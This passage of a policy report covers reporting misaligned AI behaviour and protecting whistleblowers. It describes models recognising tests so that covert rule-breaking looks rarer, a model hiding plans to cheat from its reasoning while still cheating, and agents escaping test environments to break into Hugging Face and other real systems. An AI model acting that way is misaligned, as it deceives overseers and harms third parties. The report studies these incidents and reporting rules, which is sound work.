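(1 − *r*)*m*

If *m* is 10% and the model recognises 20% of the tests, the observed rate is 8%. If retraining leaves *m* unchanged but raises recognition to 90%, the observed rate falls to 1%. The developer could then report an eightfold improvement even though the model's behaviour outside tests has not changed.

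This problem affects the best-known attempt at a fix. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the trained models were also more aware of being tested, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself reduces covert actions. By the formula, the trained o3 would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests for recognition alone to explain its result. That seems too high, so the training probably did some good, but 0.4% likely understates how often the model would act covertly in ordinary use.

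Training can also hide misaligned behaviour without stopping it. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning, it largely stopped writing down such plans but went on cheating. A developer that receives a report of deception should therefore avoid training against the reasoning that exposed it, because its staff may need that reasoning to check whether a fix has worked.

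If a reporter publishes a test scenario in full, a later model may recognise it, because developers train models on text from the web. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, holds back some tasks and puts unique strings of characters in its tests to make leaked copies easier to find. A reporter can do the same and publish a description of the scenario with one or two sample transcripts.

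### What developers can remove from an evaluator's report

Only the developer holds most of the evidence about a model's tendency to behave in misaligned ways. This evidence includes the model's private reasoning, its training data, the company's monitoring records and models that the public can't use. Evaluators see this material under agreements with the developer, which usually also govern what they may publish.

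In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate. A Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, describes how the investigation, planned as a two-day visit, grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

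OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the researchers' report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said the report omitted nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that, in making some of these choices, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after a serious incident. Their unusually candid account is evidence that a developer can influence a report without the power to veto it.

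Reuters' sources said that on 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators working inside their offices. Both companies now describe looser terms. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over the full text, but it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms, which gives it the most control over the evaluators with the least reason to be loyal to it.

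OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. One of them, Apollo, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might covertly work against the company and whether the company would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

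A stricter rule covers what Apollo learns from OpenAI's staff. If an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after confirming it independently or getting a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of casual remarks that may be mistaken. But if the only other evidence is a log that OpenAI considers confidential, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

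METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction covers some of the most relevant models, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

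Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of each team and chooses which employees they may interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomes the agreements, also concludes that they fall well short of the "employee-level" access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. Developers have tended to favour limited access, and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, advises giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. That suits a test for one known danger, but an evaluator looking for unexpected behaviour can't say in advance which records will reveal it.

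Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the cause. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. A report may have to describe serious misbehaviour without identifying its cause.

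### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on terms in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, released the first version of its standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it applies each part.

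| Part of AEF-1 | SecureBio's practice | Why it matters for a report of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for versions with and without safeguards, and says publicly if access was inadequate | A test of the wrong version may miss the behaviour |
| Conflicts of interest | Discloses funding, and never lets payment depend on results | The developer may be the evaluator's main customer |
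| Analytic autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the analysis and the wording | Developer and evaluator may disagree about whether the model lied or erred |
| Transparent methods and results | Publishes settings, tools and the dates of access | Small changes in setup can change the result |
| Sensitive information | Lets the developer identify confidential material, but not hide bad results | Evidence of a cause may overlap with trade secrets |

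Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must also publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find. A developer then knows what the evaluator will do with a finding before granting access, and has less opportunity to bargain after seeing an embarrassing one. The policy doesn't seem to need a timetable, since Transluce's sets none for behavioural flaws.

SecureBio shares each report with the developer before publication and states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where publication is appropriate, it issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Apollo Research has published some analyses separately, as it did for GPT-5, but its *Scheming research* lists its 2026 assessments of GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark under the developers' system cards. Readers of a system card normally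 see an evaluator's findings in a document the developer wrote.

AEF-1 sets conditions for a single evaluation, but a tendency such as deception needs repeated tests because each new version of a model may bring it back. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that evaluators must also be able to rerun their tests without relying on resources that somebody else can withdraw. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that groups that designed their own tests but didn't control their infrastructure were at most partially independent. Most of these projects lacked computing power more than they lacked a developer's permission, so they are only loosely comparable to METR or Apollo, though those organisations also depend on access that a developer can decline to renew.

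Commercial ties raise a similar concern. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, in which evaluators argue that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the developer.

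Neither the letter nor AEF-1 can compel a developer to admit outside evaluators. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, as Kalkar and colleagues note, but only for catastrophic risks. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to advise on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be. Until such rules apply, evaluators could at least insist on a time limit for the developer's review. The EU code's normal maximum of 30 business days would be a reasonable model.

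### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

Another developer depends less on the evaluated company's goodwill. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for flattery, deception, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. Each company relaxed some of the filters outside its own models for the tests. They exchanged results before publishing both reports on 27 August.

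Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved worryingly, especially around misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* adds that o4-mini was also among the models more willing to help with misuse, despite its good overall result. OpenAI found that Claude did well at following the right instructions when several conflicted, but less well at resisting jailbreaks. Claude's results on scheming were especially good or especially bad, depending on the test. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of questions when they were uncertain, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made up more false statements.

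The exchange gave each company warning and a chance to correct errors, and publishing on the same day stopped either from using the other's flaws for publicity first. However, Anthropic couldn't run tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it knew its own models better, so it avoided precise comparisons. Before the reports came out, both companies had also released newer models, which they said were improved but which the exchange didn't cover.

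OpenAI said the outside results validated its research priorities, and Anthropic's tests also identified areas where OpenAI's models needed work. Rivals have a commercial reason to look hard for each other's flaws, although two companies that expect to test each other again may both be lenient. The arrangement is also fragile. Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, and both companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

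### Agents that left their test environments

A misaligned tendency becomes an incident when an agent acts on it outside the test. According to Tom's Guide, the agents that entered Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and had entered outside organisations' real systems. METR was investigating those cases by October.

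The incidents became public over several months. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had found cases in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries. It blamed a combination of the test configurations, the controls and the models' growing abilities. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, AISI reported the same week that models from both companies had engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents had also hacked an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

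Press coverage gives much clearer dates for these public statements than for the private warnings to the organisations that the agents entered. The private warning matters more to a victim, which has to find out what the agent read or changed and replace any exposed passwords. Without it, the victim can't tell a runaway test from a criminal attack and may waste days looking for a criminal.

The usual order of coordinated disclosure therefore needs to change. A tester who sees an agent enter someone else's system should stop the run, save the logs and warn the system's owner the same day. The tester should also send the report to the model's developer and to the organisation that ran the test, if that is a different one. Details of how the agent got in can stay private until the owner has fixed the vulnerability. Before starting work, an evaluator should make sure that its confidentiality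 agreement permits this warning, because the owner can't wait for the developer's lawyers to approve it.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed a common procedure called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Hugging Face, which had just suffered such an incident, helped draft it with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange that would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures and recommend controls, without any one company in charge.

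Members would report three kinds of incident, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- An AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorization.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

Certain near misses would count too. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, expects these to be the most useful reports. When an agent tests a boundary and fails, there is no victim to complain, so without a report, other companies running similar agents would never hear of it. Members would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and its permissions and credentials.

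Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure and four business days to report to the exchange. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, and an update on repairs within 90 days.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company that believed its agent was attacking a simulation can give that as an explanation, but must still report the event. This rule is sensible for misaligned behaviour because nobody may ever establish why a model acted as it did. The third trigger is weaker because it depends on the operator's suspicion. An operator who wasn't watching the agent has nothing to report until the agent gains access.

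SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details. Its supporters expect the security industry's habit of sharing information to be enough, and Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback. But companies risk nothing by agreeing in principle, and California's lawsuit gives their lawyers a strong reason to object to publishing a report within 30 days.

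SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which protects people who report. NASA removes names from reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares an agent's records to an aircraft's flight recorder. In the United States, a separate agency uses those recorders to investigate crashes and has legal power to obtain evidence. SAFE would not give people who report the protection pilots get, and it would have no legal power to obtain evidence.

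In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents prompted much of the concern, were not members of the alliance when it proposed SAFE.

### Duties to tell governments

Sharing findings with other companies doesn't satisfy a legal duty to report. In its slides for NIST, the Frontier Model Forum defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated government body of a qualifying incident. Legislators differ on which incidents qualify.

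California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, such as one of more than 50 deaths, materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
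4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and now follows California's definition closely, but allows much less time to report. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines in days. The last column below shows each deadline for an event that a company discovers and recognises as reportable on Friday 5 March 2027.

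| Rule | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE (proposed) | 72 hours to tell customers about a data exposure | 8 March |
| SAFE (proposed) | Four business days to tell the exchange | 11 March |
| SAFE (proposed) | 30 days for a preliminary public report | 4 April |
| California | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 6 March |
| California | 15 days for other critical safety incidents | 20 March |
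| New York | 72 hours | 8 March |
| EU code | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 7 March |
| EU code | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 10 March |
| EU code | 10 days for a death | 15 March |
| EU code | 15 days for other serious harm, including to health or fundamental rights | 20 March |

Suppose an agent escapes from a cybersecurity test and reads another company's files, but nobody is hurt. SAFE would clearly cover this. In California, the first three kinds of incident don't fit, because there is no injury or catastrophe. The fourth might fit if the agent deceived its developer to escape. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, since a cybersecurity test isn't designed to elicit deception of the developer. But the developer could argue that the escape didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

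The bill New York's legislature first passed would have fitted this case better. It covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the wording closer to California's.

The EU code mentions cyberattacks by name, so the five-day limit could apply if the breach was serious. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before its release, and a developer could claim that exemption for an internal agent. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is debatable whether that exclusion applies to a test that reached the real world by accident.

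SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from companies, so an outside evaluator doesn't have to wait for the developer to decide whether to report. The evaluator should still check its contract first, because this channel doesn't by itself release anyone from a confidentiality agreement.

### Deadlines for a flaw that nobody can repair

Nearly all of these deadlines are for sharing information. Even SAFE's 90-day limit requires only an update on repairs. This suits misaligned behaviour, because a company can describe what an agent did long before it understands why.

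A deadline for the repair itself could do harm. The fastest way to meet it would be to train the model until the reported scenario no longer triggers the behaviour, which may only teach the model to recognise the scenario or hide its reasoning. A developer with six months could compare several explanations for the behaviour and test each repair on new scenarios. But a developer with no deadline can describe any flaw as an open research problem and say nothing for years.

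The reporter can avoid both problems by setting separate dates for each step. In the case of the agent that reads a colleague's mailbox, the employer could cut off the agent's access on the first day, and the model's developer might have two weeks to warn its other customers. After 30 days, the reporter could publish what the behaviour was, how often it occurred and under what conditions, even if nobody knew the cause, while keeping most of the test scenarios private. The EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks while a serious incident remains unresolved, and the same interval would suit the developer's progress reports.

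Early publication carries two risks. Customers may overreact to behaviour that appears only in contrived tests, but this is manageable if the report explains how realistic the test was. Developers may also become less willing to give evaluators access, as METR and Redwood feared. That risk is harder to dismiss while access depends on the developer's consent. It may justify giving a cooperative developer a few extra weeks to check the facts, but it doesn't justify withholding the warning from customers whose agents already have access to their email.

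If the developer uses a model only internally, there are no customers to warn. Other developers still need the description early, because they may train their models in similar ways and get the same tendency. The reporter should also ask to repeat the private tests on each new version before the developer gives that version wider permissions.

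## Protecting employees and contractors who report

When a developer uses a model only internally, its own staff may be the only people who know how the model misbehaves. They also see which tests a model fails before its public release. But safe harbors for outside researchers don't stop an employer from dismissing staff who report problems.

Employees also have more to lose than outside researchers, who can no longer use a product if the developer closes their accounts. An employee may lose a salary and shares worth even more. An engineer on an H-1B visa normally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the United States. A company can punish a contractor simply by letting the contract run out.

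Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, but releasing a model that failed a safety test may be perfectly legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that US federal law protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger only when they come from government employees. It is unclear whether any law would have protected someone at OpenAI who had foreseen that its agents might break into Hugging Face and had told a government body.

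### OpenAI's exit terms and the "right to warn"

In 2024 researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

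The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
2. They would let staff report anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
3. They would allow open criticism that protects trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

Lawmakers have since acted on parts of the first two. The fourth is the most contentious. Of the three measures compared below, only the EU's includes anything like it.

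### The law in California and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects some employees of frontier developers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and has covered the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that lawmakers kept that date when they postponed other parts of the Act. The third measure in the table, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is still a bill.

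| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders, plus colleagues and relatives who might suffer | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act and other listed laws, and attempts to hide them | Breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
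| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | The employer or a public authority, in either order | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager or colleague who can act |
| Going public | No explicit protection | Protected under certain conditions | No explicit protection |
| Burden of proof | If the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Once the person shows a report and a detriment, the employer must justify what it did | Much as in California, under rules borrowed from aviation law |
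| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees and other remedies under California law | Interim relief and full compensation | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees |
| Can a contract force disputes into private arbitration? | Yes | No | No |

The entry on arbitration in California comes from Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Luskin also criticises SB 53 for being vague about back pay and damages.

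Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident of certain kinds could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths seems to fall short, whereas New York's general law covers significant harm to one person. An employee also has to predict the size of a disaster that hasn't happened, which may deter anyone who is unsure from reporting.

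Only some of the flaws in earlier sections could count as catastrophic risks under SB 53. A bypass that gives expert help with a biological weapon could qualify, but one that helps a human carry out a cyberattack doesn't, because the law counts cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that reinforces delusions probably doesn't qualify either, since the harm builds up over many separate conversations. A biased hiring model doesn't qualify, but any employee can report illegal discrimination under California's older whistleblower statute, which covers breaches of law.

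SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to avoid materially false statements about them. Breaking a published safety promise can therefore be illegal, and the older statute protects any employee who reports it to the government, even if safety is not part of their job. A developer could weaken this protection by writing a vague framework.

The fine for retaliation is small. California can impose up to $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaches of SB 53's other rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a "large" developer, takes in $10,000 about every 11 minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat. A court can grant a temporary order if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the order stays in force during an appeal, which could protect an employee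 whose visa depends on the job.

SB 53 gives contractors almost no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, and can also protect the organisations they work for. Under the directive, a developer can't lawfully punish a protected report by cancelling the contract of an evaluator who works in its Dublin office, but SB 53 would not stop it from doing so in San Francisco.

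The directive protects reports of breaches of the laws it lists, so it doesn't cover reports of dangers that those laws don't address. The AI Act narrows that gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But its main rules on hiring systems don't apply until December 2027, and the directive's list doesn't include discrimination law. Until then, someone who reports a biased hiring model may have to rely on a related breach of privacy law for protection, unless their country's law goes further.

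### The AI Office's reporting channel

Insiders can report directly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language from people with a professional connection to a provider the Office supervises. A secure inbox lets the Office ask questions without learning who sent the report.

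*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and decides within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should give feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. When the channel opened in November 2025, the directive didn't yet automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act, so they depended mainly on confidentiality. They now have the directive's protection as well. An engineer in California can probably use the channel but would probably have to rely on American law if the employer retaliated.

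### The stalled federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, split equally between the two parties, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

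If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both houses.

The bill would close the largest gap in American law, because it covers dangers that break no law and sets no minimum number of deaths. Its remedies may come too late for some people. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to court if it reached no final decision within 180 days. That is three times the 60 days that a dismissed H-1B worker has. Double back pay may also not cover an employee's losses. An engineer who earned $25,000 a month and was out of work for a year would get $600,000, less than a third of the equity Kokotajlo risked. A court could add compensation for lost shares, but the engineer would have to prove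 what they were worth.

### Developers' internal policies

Developers have published little about how they handle warnings from staff. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only one of seven developers, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. A year earlier, OpenAI had told reporters that staff could use an anonymous hotline.

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously tell the executive in charge of the policy about possible breaches, and that a report about that executive's own conduct could go to board members. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns. It set no deadline for a reply and didn't say whether "staff" included contractors. SpaceXAI said in its 2025 risk framework that employees had protection when they warned government agencies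 about imminent threats to public safety. That protection helps in an emergency, but the framework includes little about what should happen inside the company before one.

SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused of wrongdoing doesn't see the report. The law doesn't specify who should investigate, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. The EU directive is better on this point because it requires an impartial person or department.

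The accord that leaders of six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September offers another possible route for staff warnings. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies committed to outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Companies could let staff appeal to that committee when managers reject a warning.

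### Two disputed dismissals

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who take their account from the Wall Street Journal, present the case as part of a pattern of silencing but acknowledge that almost nobody outside the company could prove retaliation. The timing is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed her.

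Robert Gruendel, a safety engineer at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, alleged in a November 2025 lawsuit that the company dismissed him days after he made his most direct safety complaints. According to the lawsuit, he had warned executives that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

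The burden of proof matters a great deal in cases like these because a company can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal, and it holds the performance reviews, messages and witness lists. Under SB 53, an employee need only show that the protected report contributed to the decision, and the company must then prove its own explanation. But SB 53 might not have helped either person. It wasn't yet in force when Figure dismissed Gruendel, and child-safety concerns about a chatbot would normally need to involve a breach of law to be protected.

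### A commitment that outsiders can check

Almost any company can say it doesn't tolerate retaliation, so a useful commitment defines each part of that promise precisely enough for an employee or auditor to tell when the company has broken it.

| Part | Hard to check | Easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| Protected acts | "We welcome concerns" | Staff may report dangers, legal or not, to the board and to regulators, and may go public if neither acts by a stated date |
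| Protected people | "Our team" | Employees, contractors, evaluators, applicants, former staff and anyone who helps them |
| Forbidden responses | "No retaliation" | No dismissal, loss of shares, bad reference, refusal to renew a contract or attempt to identify an anonymous reporter |
| Burden of proof | The company investigates itself | For two years after a report, the company must justify any penalty to an independent arbiter |
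| Remedy | "Appropriate action" | The company keeps paying the person during the dispute and, if it loses, restores their job and shares |
| Figures | None | Yearly numbers of reports, reply times, outcomes and departures among reporters |

The EU directive is a good source for the list of forbidden responses because it includes industry blacklists, damage to someone's reputation on social media, and psychiatric referrals, which a promise against dismissal alone would not cover. The ban on identifying reporters fills a gap in SB 53, which doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. These promises should also be in employment and supplier contracts, because a company can delete them from its website after an embarrassing report.

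Published figures can reveal a pattern that a single case can't. Suppose that 20 people report concerns and five of them leave within a year, while 10% of all staff leave. At that rate, we would expect two of the 20 to leave, and five or more would leave by chance only about 4% of the time. This wouldn't prove retaliation, since people who report problems may already be unhappy, but it would justify asking an auditor to look at the five cases. A small company should combine several years of figures so that readers can't guess who reported.

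From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymised report each year on the warnings received from covered employees. The reports will help show whether people use the law, but if they give only a total for all developers, readers will learn little about how any one company treats its staff.

### An engineer whose warning is overruled

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests an unreleased model on 1 March 2027 and finds that it gives expert help with a dangerous pathogen in 6 of 200 attempts. The company, which also offers its models in the EU, has said in its published framework that it will not release such a model without further safeguards. The engineer's manager calls the test unrealistic and keeps the release date of 12 March. This example is invented, but Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak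 oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule.

The engineer should first report the result in writing inside the company, unless that seems dangerous or pointless. The report should quote the framework, give the test figures and ask for a board decision before 12 March. Anonymity may offer little protection, because if only four people know the result, the company would have only four people to consider. An anonymous reporter may also struggle to prove retaliation later, because the company can say it didn't know who had complained. Signing the report creates clearer evidence that the company knew, but it also makes the engineer an easier target.

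The engineer can contact regulators at the same time, because neither California nor the EU requires an internal report first. The ordinary timetables are too slow for this release.

| Response | Latest date |
|---|---|
| AI Office confirms receipt | 10 March |
| *Planned release* | *12 March* |
| AI Office decides whether it can handle the case | 19 March |
| Company's first monthly update | About 1 April |
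| AI Office gives feedback in an ordinary case | About 1 June |
| Officers and directors see the report, if they had their first-quarter briefing before 1 March | 30 June |

Only the confirmation is due before the release, so the engineer should mark every report as urgent and put the release date in its first line.

**In California, the engineer should tell the attorney general about both the danger and the broken promise.** Reporting the danger protects the engineer before release, if testing for such risks is part of their job. A software engineer on another team might have to wait until the company breaks its framework, because SB 53 and the older statute protect reports of violations, and a planned release may not be a violation yet. The EU directive avoids this problem by covering breaches that are very likely to occur. Reporting the broken promise gives the attorney general a clear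 reason to act. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger when nobody has broken the law.

The engineer should describe the evidence and say where the company keeps it, instead of copying large numbers of files. A 2016 US law protects people who give trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly cover reports of dangers that break no law, which is another reason to mention the framework. The engineer should see an employment lawyer before sending anything outside the company.

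**Going public carries the greatest legal risk in California.** SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when people are in imminent danger. The EU directive protects it if the authorities take no appropriate action within the time allowed, or if the person reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. An engineer at the company's Paris office might therefore be protected when making a statement that could get a colleague in San Francisco fired.

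Some people resign before they speak out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote publicly that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. Resigning removes the threat of dismissal, but confidentiality agreements usually continue, and the person can no longer see whether the company fixes the problem. If the engineer goes public, the statement should say that the model failed a test and that the company released it anyway, but leave out the prompts, the answers and the name of the pathogen.

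### The case for confidentiality

The security reasons for keeping a bypass secret also apply to insiders' documents, some of which could help a competitor. An employee may also see only part of the evidence. In the example, the manager may know that another team repeated the test with the final safeguards and got no dangerous answers. A public warning would then frighten customers and damage the reputations of people who had done their jobs properly.

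Most of these objections are much weaker against a confidential report to a regulator. California exempts such reports from its public-records law and tells officials to strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on. EU authorities may use trade secrets only as needed to follow up on the report. An official can also ask the company for the second team's results, which the engineer may not be able to do. A mistaken alarm then mainly takes up the time of the people who check it.

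Both laws protect employees who are honestly mistaken if they had reasonable grounds for their belief. The directive also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information, and it protects the identity of anyone accused in a report while the investigation continues. SB 53 is less consistent because it requires only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel but "reasonable cause" for protection from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

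A harder objection to these protections is that staff may stop writing frank assessments if any colleague can send them to a regulator. A safety team needs to record tentative doubts, many of which turn out to be wrong. But fear of punishment also keeps people from writing things down, and nobody has good data on which effect is larger. A company can reduce both effects by recording why it rejected a warning, what evidence it relied on, and who made the decision. Staff could then see whether the company had an answer to the warning, and a regulator who received the warning would also receive the answer.
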